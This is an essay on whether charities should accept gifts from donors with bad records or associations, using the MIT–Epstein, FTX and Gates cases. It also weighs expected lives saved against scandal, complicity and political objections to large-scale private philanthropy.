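Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. He spent 13 months in jail. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had taken $100,000 from him in 2002, and after his conviction it took nine more gifts totaling $750,000. When the public learned of this in 2019, MIT hired a law firm to investigate. The resulting report, Braceras, Chunias and Martin's *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2020), draws on interviews with 59 witnesses.

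Epstein began by testing whether MIT would take his money. Some universities would not, and Harvard barred his donations after his conviction, according to Vox's *How charities should handle the next Jeffrey Epstein* (2026). In 2012 he sent MIT two gifts of $50,000 for the research of Seth Lloyd, an engineering professor, "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's, and nobody who handled the first gift realised who Epstein was. MIT's president signed a thank-you letter to Epstein.

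In May 2013 Epstein sent $100,000 to Joi Ito, the director of the Media Lab, a research centre at MIT. One of Ito's staff had already warned him about Epstein's record, and Ito had asked various influential people for their opinion. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, answered, "I would take Berlusconi's money, so why not Jeff."

MIT's head of fundraising at first told Ito that the university would not take Epstein's money. After Ito objected, three senior administrators decided to keep the gift and to allow more gifts, provided they were anonymous, fairly small and not tied to a particular use. Braceras and colleagues think all three acted in good faith. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, and the administrators were trying to pay for research without giving Epstein respect or influence.

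All three conditions soon weakened. Epstein's websites advertised his support for MIT, and a press release called him an "MIT Financier" and credited him with a children's coding project that he had not funded. By the end of 2014, one of the administrators was willing to accept several million dollars, although Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once. $300,000 of his money supported one researcher, whom he had introduced to Ito. The lab hired the researcher largely because Epstein was helping to pay for him.

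Epstein also visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 to meet Ito and well-known scientists. Some staff called Epstein Voldemort. One man told the investigators that he had greeted Epstein in place of a female assistant who was uncomfortable around him.

In February 2019, after newspapers had published new details of Epstein's crimes, the lab's staff turned down $25,000 from him. One of them pointed out that the lab had just given a prize to the founders of the #MeToo movement. Federal agents arrested Epstein in July on sex-trafficking charges, and he died in custody the next month. Ito resigned in September. In *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, he had promised to raise as much for survivors of trafficking as the lab had received from Epstein. MIT promised in MIT News' *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2020) to give the full $850,000 to a charity for survivors of sexual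 abuse.

People at MIT objected on different grounds. Ethan Zuckerman, who ran a centre at the lab, had urged Ito in 2013 to break with Epstein, and he decided to leave when the gifts became public. His group worked on social justice, and in a statement quoted in Rayne's *In Epstein's Wake*, he said it was hard to do that work "with a straight face" in a place that had violated its own values. He was objecting to complicity, and his objection would have been just as strong if the gifts had stayed secret.

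In a letter quoted in Harrington's *Tainted Donors, Tainted Dollars?*, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, said that MIT had helped raise Epstein's reputation, which had distracted people from his crimes. This is reputation laundering, or using gifts to respectable institutions to make a bad name look clean.

There is good evidence that it worked on at least one person, Ito, who told the investigators that Epstein's distinguished friends had largely convinced him. The woman who introduced the two men advised Ito to answer critics by listing the scientists and universities that Epstein had funded. Each institution that took Epstein's money therefore made it easier for the next to do so. The investigation did not cover the much more important question of whether the respect Epstein gained also helped him to abuse more girls.

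### Lessig on taking money in secret

Much of the anger at MIT was about secrecy. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito's, replied in a 2019 essay that a university that takes such a man's money should at least keep the gift secret, so that he gets no credit for it. As Rahwan and Leuker summarise the essay, Lessig distinguishes donors whose wealth came from doing harm from those whose businesses are merely controversial, and thinks gifts from the first group should be anonymous if anyone accepts them at all.

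According to Köver and Fanta's *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*, Lessig called taking Epstein's money a mistake and wrote that, having been sexually abused himself, he should have been the first to warn Ito. He sued the *New York Times* over a headline he thought misrepresented him, and in *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* he repeats that taking the money was wrong "even if anonymous".

Anonymity didn't stop Epstein from gaining prestige and connections through his gifts to MIT. An article quoted in *The ethics of accepting ‘anonymous’ donations from bad actors* (2019) argues that anonymous gifts put the money to better use and bring the donor no prestige or connections, because the public never hears about them. But Epstein publicised his support anyway, and the scientists he wanted to know met him in person. Secrecy could only have kept him from impressing strangers, who were probably less useful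 to him.

It also put MIT in the position of hiding things. When a Reuters reporter asked about Epstein in January 2015, the Media Lab correctly denied the claims in his press releases but did not mention his actual gifts. Robert Millard, who chaired MIT's governing body, warned Ito that an anonymous gift is not the same as a secret one. He later explained that there is nothing wrong with a donor asking for privacy, but an institution should not insist on secrecy.

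Harrington adds that anonymity silenced the people with most at stake, since nobody can consult staff, students or victims about a gift they don't know exists. The philosopher Kate Manne, who was angrier, complained that Lessig's essay treated Ito, Lessig himself and the lab's staff as victims and never mentioned the girls. Her complaint doesn't refute the case for anonymity, but the girls are the people an institution is most likely to forget when it weighs research money against its own embarrassment.

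### Whether to accept $1 million

Some of the people who advised Ito still think he was right, because they believe society is better off when bad people's money goes to good uses. Negroponte held this view, which Columbia Journalism Review calls the "transmutation" argument. Derek Bok, then president of Harvard, made a similar argument in 1979. According to WGBH's *Harvard, MIT and Epstein's Dirty Money* (2019), he wrote that accepting a gift does not endorse the donor and that the tangible benefits should generally outweigh symbolic objections.

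Whether they do depends on the amounts. Suppose a man with a criminal record offers $1 million to a malaria charity that saves one life for every $5,000. The number of lives the charity can expect to save by accepting is

lives saved by the gift − lives lost when other donors leave − lives the money would have saved anyway − lives lost because the donor's standing improves.

The gift saves 200 people. If accepting it leads other donors to withdraw $1 million that would have funded equally good work, 200 others die and there is no net gain. But donors who leave one charity may give to another. If half of the withdrawn money goes to equally good charities, donors would have to withdraw $2 million to cancel the gift's benefit.

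A charity won't know in advance whether there will be a scandal, so it has to use expected values. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| What the charity allows for | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| The gift pays for malaria medicine | +200 |
| A 10% chance of a scandal that costs $4 million in other gifts | −80 |
| A 25% chance that he would otherwise give the $1 million to an equally good charity | −50 |
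| A 10% chance that his improved standing lets him sell fake malaria tablets that kill 300 people | −30 |
| Total | +40 |

On these figures the charity should accept, but only just. If the chance of a scandal were 15 per cent instead of 10, the total would be zero. The table slightly understates the case for accepting, because if another charity took his money instead, that would also improve his standing and carry some risk of scandal.

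What the donor would otherwise do with the money can matter more than anything else. The Ethics Centre quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who sums up the case for accepting by asking whether we would rather Epstein or a scientist had $5 million. The question assumes that a refused donor keeps his money. If he would spend it on a yacht, refusing saves nobody. If he would use it to bribe drug inspectors, accepting does even more good than the table shows. But if he would go to the next charity on his list, as Epstein went from one university to another, the world may lose nothing from a refusal, though the refusal also does little to protect the people his reputation would help him harm next. Refusing is much more effective at denying him respect when most other charities also refuse.

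MIT's administrators got an easy calculation wrong. The $750,000 that MIT took from Epstein after his conviction, spread over more than five years, was about one-eighth of 1 per cent of the donations it received in 2019 alone. Insisting on small gifts limited what MIT could gain but didn't limit the scandal to the same extent, because people were outraged that it had taken any money from Epstein. One of the three administrators, Gregory Morgan, even wrote in 2017 that they should assume everything would eventually become public.

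Ito was also badly placed to weigh the risks, because Epstein put $1.25 million into Ito's private ventures in addition to giving the Media Lab $525,000. A charity should not leave this kind of decision to someone who profits from the donor's friendship.

The table leaves out complicity, and it doesn't need to include it. Someone may reasonably refuse to work in a place that hides its dealings with a sex offender, however good its research is. But refusing a gift does more harm in some cases than in others. A rich university that turns down $100,000 may have to postpone a project. If a malaria charity turns down $1 million, 200 people may die as a result, most of them young children, so the charity would need a much better reason to refuse than its own discomfort.

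### Stolen money and FTX

The same calculation would justify a charity in keeping stolen money whenever the theft was large enough and the medicine cheap enough. If saving 200 lives could justify keeping a stolen $1 million, it could also justify the charity's staff stealing the money themselves. Most people think both are wrong, because the money isn't the thief's to give. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism allows for side constraints like this one. A strict utilitarian could reach the same conclusion by counting the victims' losses and the damage to public trust, but the victims have a claim to the money whatever the result of that calculation.

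Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made this a practical problem for effective altruists. He was the movement's best-known donor after Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and his FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million to charities and researchers in 2022. That November FTX collapsed, and its customers discovered that he had been spending their deposits. The fund's staff and MacAskill, who had advised it, resigned within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

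FTX's new managers, acting for its creditors, asked recipients to return the money. Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Metropolitan Museum returned $550,000. The bankruptcy plan later gave most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, though many missed a large rise in the price of their cryptocurrency. Their repayment doesn't mean Bankman-Fried was entitled to give their money away.

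Restitution is harder when an innocent charity has already spent the money. If it used a stolen $1 million to buy malaria medicine, it can repay the victims only with other people's donations, which might have saved another 200 lives. The law can still require repayment, since the charity gave the thief nothing of value. That seems fair when the charity still has the money. Once the money is spent, both sides have a serious claim, and a partial settlement may be the best outcome.

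By contrast, the investigators did not trace Epstein's MIT gifts to theft, and he left an estate worth more than $500 million, from which his victims could seek compensation. MIT's promise of $850,000 to a survivors' charity was a way to make amends and give up what it had gained, rather than a return of stolen property.

### Gates's meetings with Epstein

The objection to Bill Gates concerns his association with Jeffrey Epstein, not the source of his money. In July 2026 the Gates Foundation published a three-page summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. *The Gates Foundation met with Epstein about 30 times despite staff concerns* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Gates and foundation staff had roughly 30 meetings with Epstein between 2011 and 2014. They mostly discussed a fund that would pool rich people's gifts for global health. Gates eventually decided that Epstein had misrepresented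 how willing the donors were, and the foundation dropped the idea.

Gates knew about Epstein's conviction, and employees warned him about the risk to the foundation's reputation. He was aware of such concerns when the conversations began in 2011, according to the review quoted in KIRO 7's *Bill Gates ignored repeated warnings about Epstein, independent Gates Foundation review finds* (2026). He told a congressional committee in June that the meetings had been a "grave error in judgment".

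Reuters' *Gates Foundation engaged with Epstein but made no payments to him* (2026) reports that WilmerHale's review also found no evidence that the foundation paid Epstein or took part in his crimes. Nobody has accused Gates in connection with those crimes, and he denies having known about the abuse. But WilmerHale did not have access to his personal communications or look into his private dealings with Epstein.

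Gates's gifts have attracted suspicion too. Epstein claimed to have arranged a $2 million donation from Gates to the Media Lab and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Braceras and colleagues found nothing to suggest that either man had passed on Epstein's money, and Gates flatly denies that Epstein had anything to do with his gift. Ito had once suggested that Epstein could hide the source of his money by swapping donations with someone else's foundation. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) said that this idea seemed to have worked, which goes further than the evidence.

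A new health fund might have saved many lives. If it had raised $100 million for work as cost-effective as the malaria charity's, it would have saved 20,000 people, so even a 1 per cent chance of success meant an expected 200 lives saved. But Gates hardly needed Epstein to find rich donors, since in 2010 he and Warren Buffett had started the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Epstein's help therefore added little, while Gates's visits gave Epstein the sort of connection that had impressed Ito.

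Critics can fairly use Gates's meetings with Epstein as evidence about his judgment and about how carefully the foundation chose its partners. One grant, for work related to polio, went to an institute whose president Epstein had introduced to Gates. The meetings don't show how many lives the foundation's vaccines have saved, which was uncertain for other reasons. A clinic that returned $1 million of Gates's money because of his dinners with Epstein would have less to spend on its patients and would not help Epstein's victims.

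The contact with Epstein may still reduce the number of lives saved if it discourages other donors. Buffett, who has sent most of his charitable gifts to the foundation, left it out of his donations in 2026. Pollard reports that Buffett called the association "distasteful" but gave as his main reason that his three children were ready to manage his fortune. Even if the association was decisive, the effect on lives saved depends on what Buffett's children fund instead.

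### What the public and fundraisers would refuse

Rahwan and Leuker tested which of these objections ordinary people share. They asked 2,019 Americans whether an institution should accept a gift, and each participant read about only one donor.

| What the donor did | Source of the money | Participants who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually abused women | Not his crimes | 36% |
| Ran fraudulent investment schemes | Not his crimes | 52% |
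| Ran fraudulent investment schemes | The fraud | 18% |
| Hid the health risks of a product | The product | 22% |

The source of the money clearly matters, since support for the investment fraudster fell by 34 percentage points when his gift came from the fraud. But ownership can't be the only concern, because participants were less willing to take money from the sexual abuser than from the fraudster who gave from other funds, even though neither gift came from the donor's wrongdoing. They may have been thinking of respectability, complicity or contamination, but their answers don't show which. Participants who wanted to reject the gift also reported more anger and disgust.

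In later studies, Rahwan and Leuker varied the gift between $100 and $100,000. The size made little difference to the public, but only 50 per cent of professional fundraisers accepted the larger gift, compared with 67 per cent for the smaller one. They may have been right that large gifts bring more attention and influence. But if a scandal does about the same damage whatever the size of the gift, a $100 gift from a criminal is hardly worth the risk. Anonymity made people only slightly more willing to accept.

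The researchers deliberately did not mention what an institution would lose by refusing a gift. Participants who ignored the difference between $100 and $100,000 did not know whether the money would buy medicine or a new carpet. If saving a life costs $5,000, the larger gift could save 20 people, and some participants might have changed their minds if they had known that.

Few charities seem to have decided in advance what they would do about such gifts. In a separate survey of 52 fundraisers, half had dealt with a tainted donor, though typically only about one in a hundred of their donors was a problem. Eighteen said their institution had a policy, and only four of those policies ruled out gifts from criminals. Candid's *Tainted money and tainted donors* notes that professional codes of ethics often give no explicit advice either. People also disagree about who counts as tainted. One former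 member of the Media Lab was more appalled by MIT's ties to the industrialist David Koch, who had funded groups that deny climate change, than by its ties to Epstein.

The cases of Rockefeller, the Sacklers, Epstein, Bankman-Fried and Gates are poor evidence of how often gifts from donors with bad records or associations do harm, because they are famous for their scandals. Charities presumably accept many such gifts without anyone noticing and refuse others without announcing it, so nobody knows how many gifts do good without publicity for each one that ends in scandal. The cases are even weaker evidence about philanthropists in general, since nearly all donors have no such record or associations.

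## Political objections to large private giving

A billionaire who made his fortune honestly and means well can still decide which diseases get money and how schools teach, although nobody elected him. Several political theorists object to large private giving for reasons like this. Their objections don't depend on the donor's motive, sacrifice or friends, and they are the strongest such grounds for discounting the lives a gift saves. Some critics object to particular gifts, some to the freedom that donors claim, and some to the laws that produce huge fortunes and then subsidise giving them away.

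### Public money under private control

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues that philanthropists are not spending only their own money. American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, so the government in effect pays part of each gift they deduct. This subsidy cost the federal government more than $50 billion in 2016. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich calculates that in 2017 a $1,000 gift to a food bank cost a middle-income donor $850 but a donor in the top tax bracket only $610. He expected about 90 per cent of taxpayers to get no subsidy after that year's tax reform, because they would take the standard deduction instead of listing their gifts.

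At the top tax rate, the vain donor's $1 million would cost him $610,000 and other taxpayers $390,000, if he could deduct all of it. Those taxpayers would have paid for 78 of the 200 lives and had no say in the gift. In his 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, Scott Alexander estimates that about 0.9 per cent of the federal budget went to causes such as fighting malaria and tuberculosis. At that rate, the Treasury would have spent about $3,500 of the $390,000 on them, less than the price of saving one life, so judged by lives alone the taxpayers got a bargain. But Reich objects to the rule itself, which would have given the donor the same $390,000 for building a concert hall, and which gives the largest subsidies to rich people's favourite causes.

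Reich's other complaint, that foundations hold power without accountability, would remain if the subsidy disappeared. A company that displeases its customers loses money, and a politician who displeases voters loses office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. As Reich puts it, "There's no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates." American law requires a foundation to pay out only 5 per cent of its assets a year and to file a basic tax form, and it lets the founder's wishes bind the foundation forever. He thinks this much unaccountable power conflicts with political equality, even when a foundation uses it well.

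Reich mainly blames the laws, and he doesn't want to abolish foundations. Because foundations answer to nobody, they can pay for experiments that might fail or take decades, which politicians and companies tend to avoid. Andrew Carnegie helped build more than 1,500 public libraries, on condition that towns contributed too, and the towns later took over the whole cost. This defence applies better to research into a new malaria vaccine than to buying the same tablets every year, which Reich would presumably want governments to take over.

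Reich would limit foundations to about a hundred years and replace the deduction with a flat tax credit, for example 25 per cent of any gift up to a maximum credit of $1,000. If the vain donor were willing to part with at most $610,000, the credit would reduce his gift from $1 million to $611,000, which would save about 122 people instead of 200. To save the other 78, Congress would have to spend nearly all the recovered tax revenue on malaria. Fairer tax treatment of donors could therefore mean fewer lives saved, although a donor who didn't care about the deduction would give as much as before.

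Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to an essay by Reich, proposes using the subsidy for a public contest instead. Anyone could propose a use for $10 million or $50 million, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners. The reply accepts that billionaires might then give less and that the public would have to decide how to make up the shortfall. A jury might choose to fund malaria control, but the scheme would not require it to.

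Alexander thinks the critics exaggerate the power of philanthropists. He put billionaires' giving at about $10 billion a year, when the federal budget was 400 times larger. He also argues that having many funders protects the public from the government's mistakes. For example, when President George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, billionaires helped keep the field alive. Reich largely agrees about the value of having many funders, which puzzles Alexander. They disagree more about whether the very rich should have so much influence through their giving.

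### Saving people without consulting them

Comparing budgets can understate a donor's power, because a small gift can steer a much larger amount of public money. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings gives an example in her interview with Wisehart (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022). The Gates Foundation offered money to American states applying for federal education grants, on condition that their plans matched its priorities for reform. Although nobody took a bribe and everyone involved may have wanted better schools, she argues that voters should control their schools and that the foundation's money gave it influence over decisions that were theirs.

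Her second objection is to paternalism, by which she means trying to influence people for their own good, with or without force, in a way that treats their judgment as inferior. Saunders-Hastings and Reich (2024), in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, describe rich parents who set up a trust for their grown-up children that releases money at 18, 30 and 45 if the children meet certain conditions. The children can refuse, and they are better off if they accept, but the arrangement is still insulting to them. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think a foundation can wrong the people it helps in the same way, and that people affected by its decisions should therefore have real influence over those decisions.

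The critics' main example is an AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but more mothers were dying from pregnancy-related causes and child mortality had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary clinics. The head of the Global Fund, which worked with the foundation, conceded that there might have been a "distorting effect" but said that his organisation didn't fund local health in general.

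If the programme did take doctors away from mothers and children, the resulting deaths should be subtracted from the lives it saved, so this part of the objection doesn't discount lives. The charge of paternalism, by contrast, would apply even if every effect had been good. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the good effects of the Gates Foundation's work probably far outweigh the bad. They also say it would seem outrageous for the American government to have blocked the programme, since Botswana's elected officials had accepted it. They object to the terms on which the foundation gave, and would leave donors wide discretion over whether and where to give.

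Saunders-Hastings would allow tax deductions only for unrestricted gifts, and she admires GiveDirectly, which gives poor households cash to spend as they choose. But respect for people's choices doesn't always favour cash. She points out that giving vaccines needn't be paternalistic where cash wouldn't enable people to get them. The same is true of malaria medicine in a district where no shop sells it. Replacing the medicine with cash could also do much less good, since GiveWell estimates that the Chad grant does about 16 times as much good as cash. A donor who keeps buying medicine but gives local officials and parents more say over how workers deliver it can meet much of her objection and still save nearly as many lives.

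### Giving as the repayment of a debt

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, questions whether donors have a right to the money in the first place. The argument of Cordelli (2016), in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, has four main steps:

1. People are fully entitled to what they have left after tax only if their institutions give everyone what justice requires.
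2. Governments in countries such as the United States provide too little basic education and health care. Rich people gain from this, because they pay less tax than a just system would need and can buy these services privately.
3. People who benefit from an injustice, or who share responsibility for it as citizens, owe compensation to those it harms.
4. A debtor has no right to decide, according to personal taste, whether to repay or whom to repay.

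On this view, much of what looks like generosity is repayment. Cordelli thinks donors should set aside their own preferences and first provide things that people can't wait for, such as primary education and maternal care, and that governments should restrict tax relief to these causes. She also thinks the rich have a duty to campaign for fairer institutions. In *The Duties of Private Donors*, she treats their duty to give as a temporary one that public institutions should eventually take over.

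According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), Kant similarly thought that people could usually afford to be charitable because unjust governments had favoured them, and he doubted whether a rich man's help then deserved to be called beneficence. On this view, the vain donor would deserve no more admiration for his $1 million than someone who pays an overdue bill. Praising him might still be useful on Sidgwick's grounds, since few people in his position pay what they owe.

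Cordelli condemns the donor's freedom to choose, but not the gift of medicine. Chappell is reluctant to rebuke inefficient donors, but Cordelli would judge the man who builds a concert hall more harshly, because she would say he is spending money he owes to people in need.

Chappell therefore considers Cordelli's argument favourable to effective altruism. If the rich have no right to indulge their tastes, they may be obliged to give as well as they can, and he thinks that giving to the best global health charities would do more for justice than sending the money to the US Treasury. But Cordelli's essay concerns debts to fellow citizens, and this reply doesn't address who is owed the money. If I owe my neighbour $100, I can't settle the debt by giving the money to a needier stranger. Similarly, an American donor can't compensate an American family for bad schools by buying tablets for children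 in Chad.

An American billionaire may also owe something to people in Chad, if unjust international rules helped to make him rich, but that would need a separate argument. A libertarian would reject the first step of Cordelli's argument and say that the money belongs to the billionaire, provided he acquired it fairly. Someone who accepts all four steps still has to estimate how much the billionaire would own in a just society, since the argument covers only the excess. Even if he owes nearly everything to his fellow citizens, letting children die in order to repay exactly the people he owes would be hard to defend.

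### Whether gifts protect an unjust system

The journalist Anand Giridharadas goes further than these theorists and thinks some gifts do more harm than good. In *Winners Take All*, he accepts that giving and other good works by the elite relieve pain and save lives. But he argues that they also improve the image of people who have done well out of the present system and calm public anger at them, which weakens demand for public solutions, such as higher taxes or stricter regulation, that would help many more people.

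In an interview with CityLab (2018), he describes donors as ranging from shrewd to naive, and says Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, would be less of a problem if money drove him. His argument doesn't require donors to be cynical, only that the public and politicians go easier on a company because its owner gives to charity. It extends the complaint about reputation laundering from individual wrongdoers to a whole class of donors.

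Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Giridharadas wasn't sure when the economist Jason Furman asked him whether it was still better for rich people to give than not. He thought philanthropy had won Zuckerberg a "free pass" from politicians, and that "we would be better off" if Zuckerberg had bought a yacht. He also suggested that thousands of people might have lived if the Sacklers hadn't spent twenty years buying museum wings, because the government and journalists would have come after them sooner.

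This is a claim about consequences, so the lives a gift saves should be weighed against the lives lost because of it. Suppose the owner of a product that kills 10,000 people a year gives $1 million to a malaria charity and saves 200 people. If the gift delays regulators by just over a week, it saves nobody on balance. A delay of that length is quite believable but nearly impossible to detect, and Giridharadas offers no way to measure how long a donation delayed any investigation of Facebook or Purdue.

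Giridharadas's argument is also weaker against some donors than others. Museum wings don't save lives, so if they protected the Sacklers, there were no saved lives to weigh against the harm. Lashinsky (2019), in *An Insider Takes Aim at Corporate America’s ‘Elite Charade’*, reports that Giridharadas spoke well of Gates's work in African countries whose governments couldn't solve the problems themselves. He objected mainly to Gates's power to set public policy in the United States.

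### The harm done in making a fortune

Peter Buffett, a son of Warren Buffett, made a related complaint in the *New York Times*, where he called large-scale philanthropy "conscience laundering" and argued that it let the rich sleep better while inequality stayed as it was. According to a reply on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, Bill Gates's foundation had saved an estimated five million lives, so he had done as much harm as good only if making his money was morally equivalent to causing five million deaths.

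Most harms done in business aren't deaths, but GiveWell's moral weights allow a rough comparison. They value preventing a young child's death as much as doubling one person's consumption for 116 years. Suppose a software company overcharges people who spend $40,000 a year by $100 each, and that halving someone's consumption is as bad as doubling it is good. The company would have to take about $3.2 million in overcharges to do as much harm as one child's death. A $200 billion fortune made entirely this way would do as much harm as about 62,000 deaths, which is a great deal of harm, but about 1% of that of five million deaths.

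The result changes if the victims are poor. Taking $100 each from people who live on $1,000 a year does as much harm as one death once the total reaches about $76,000, so a $200 billion fortune made that way would do as much harm as about 2.6 million deaths. The Oxford reply is therefore convincing about Gates, even if the five million figure is several times too high, but it would be much less convincing about someone who got rich by underpaying very poor workers. It fails for someone who made a fortune from a lethal product and gives to museums.

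Even when a donor's gifts do far more good than the business did harm, that doesn't show that society should allow such fortunes. A reader of the Oxford post objected that the same wealth might have done even more good if other people had held it. As with the donor who sold fake malaria tablets, comparing the good with the harm helps in judging a whole life, but judging the gift requires knowing what would otherwise have happened to the money.

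### What else could happen to the money

Chappell's main reply to the political critics is that, since billionaires exist, it is better that they spend their money in ways that help people effectively. Saying so is compatible with trying to change the system that made them so rich. He argues that if private philanthropy did more harm than good, a billionaire might do best to send extra money to the Treasury. He doubts that many critics believe this, and notes that the federal budget is not designed to do as much good as possible for everyone impartially.

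The reply works well against anyone who would rather see the vain donor keep his $1 million than spend it on malaria medicine. It is weaker against Reich, who is asking which laws a country should have. A donor has to take the tax system as it is, but a legislature can compare it with one in which the money never becomes a private fortune. Giridharadas can also answer that a gift changes how people treat the donor as well as how the money is used.

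Much then depends on what billionaires would otherwise have done with the taxed money. Alexander estimates that about a quarter of their giving goes to global health and development, so taxing away $1 billion of their gifts would take about $250 million from those causes and return about $9 million through the federal budget. If the tax instead took $1 billion that billionaires would have spent on yachts, those causes would gain the $9 million and lose nothing. Critics who want higher taxes on the rich therefore have a much stronger case, measured in lives, when they target money that would not have been donated.

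### Whether attacking donors costs lives

Alexander worries that if people attack billionaires for giving but not for living in luxury, some will buy yachts instead of giving. He observes that Zuckerberg attracted years of criticism for giving $100 million to schools in Newark, New Jersey, while hardly anyone mentioned his $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe. Alexander thinks Gates may have saved ten million lives, and he imagines Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, seeing how people treat Gates and deciding that philanthropy isn't worth the trouble. He concludes that people who dislike billionaires should criticise their mansions rather than their giving.

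Even a tiny effect on giving would be serious. Suppose criticism lowers the chance that someone gives $1 billion to malaria charities from 50 to 49.9 per cent. The expected loss is $1 million, enough to save about 180 to 290 lives at $3,500 to $5,500 per life. If years of hostility lowered the chance by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 9,000 to 14,000 lives. These figures would be smaller if the donor might have chosen a less effective cause, or if so large a gift raised the cost of saving each life.

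But criticism can also do good, and benefits of a similar size would cancel the loss. The assumptions in this table are invented, and it uses the same prices per life throughout.

| Possible effect of criticism | Assumption | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives nothing | 0.1 points less chance of a $1 billion gift for malaria | −180 to −290 |
| Another donor gives better | 0.1 points more chance that $1 billion goes to malaria instead of a concert hall | +180 to +290 |
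| Taxes become fairer | 0.1 points more chance of a reform that raises $100 billion, with 0.9% going to global health | +160 to +260 |
| A donor has less hold over public policy | Regulators act one day sooner against a product that kills 10,000 people a year | +27 |

The row on taxes probably overstates how many lives they would save, because government aid seldom saves lives as cheaply as GiveWell's best charities do, and Alexander's 0.9 per cent predates the cuts of 2025. The row also leaves out whatever good the other 99.1 per cent of the revenue would do. Some benefits that the critics care about, such as voters' control over their schools, don't appear in the table. A person can value these benefits and still understand how many lives are at stake, but should be willing to say roughly how many lives the benefits are worth.

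The table also suggests that the effect of criticism depends on its target. Criticizing the tax deduction or a $1 billion concert hall may bring the benefits without doing much to discourage malaria donors, while sneering at all billionaires' gifts risks the whole loss. Chappell adds that denouncing effective giving offers "moral cover" to comfortable people who would rather not give.

Alexander tried to find out how the public treats donors by classifying the first 25 relevant tweets he found about each of several gifts. For Zuckerberg's gift to Newark, 19 were negative and 2 positive, while for Gates's work on malaria, 6 were negative and 15 positive. The samples are tiny, and Alexander did the classifying himself. Still, they suggest that a billionaire who wanted approval in 2019 would have done better to fight malaria than to reform schools, the opposite of the incentive Alexander fears.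 They also make it less likely that the Newark gift was still protecting Zuckerberg much by then.

There is little evidence on whether criticism changes what donors do, and Alexander offers none. Montealegre and colleagues found in experiments that thinking about reputation changed which causes people chose, but their participants weren't billionaires facing a hostile press. Saunders-Hastings says that philanthropy changes in response to public norms. She and Reich note a recent increase in unrestricted gifts, notably from MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, but they don't show that criticism caused it.

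An older case suggests that a determined donor can withstand heavy criticism. Rockefeller met widespread criticism when he asked Congress to charter his foundation, and in 1911 his advisers proposed limiting its life to a hundred years. Congress never granted the charter, so he set up the foundation under New York law in 1913, without the limit. The public therefore got the gift on worse terms than his advisers had offered. However, Rockefeller had already been giving money away for decades, and a billionaire who has yet to make a first large gift may be much easier to deter.
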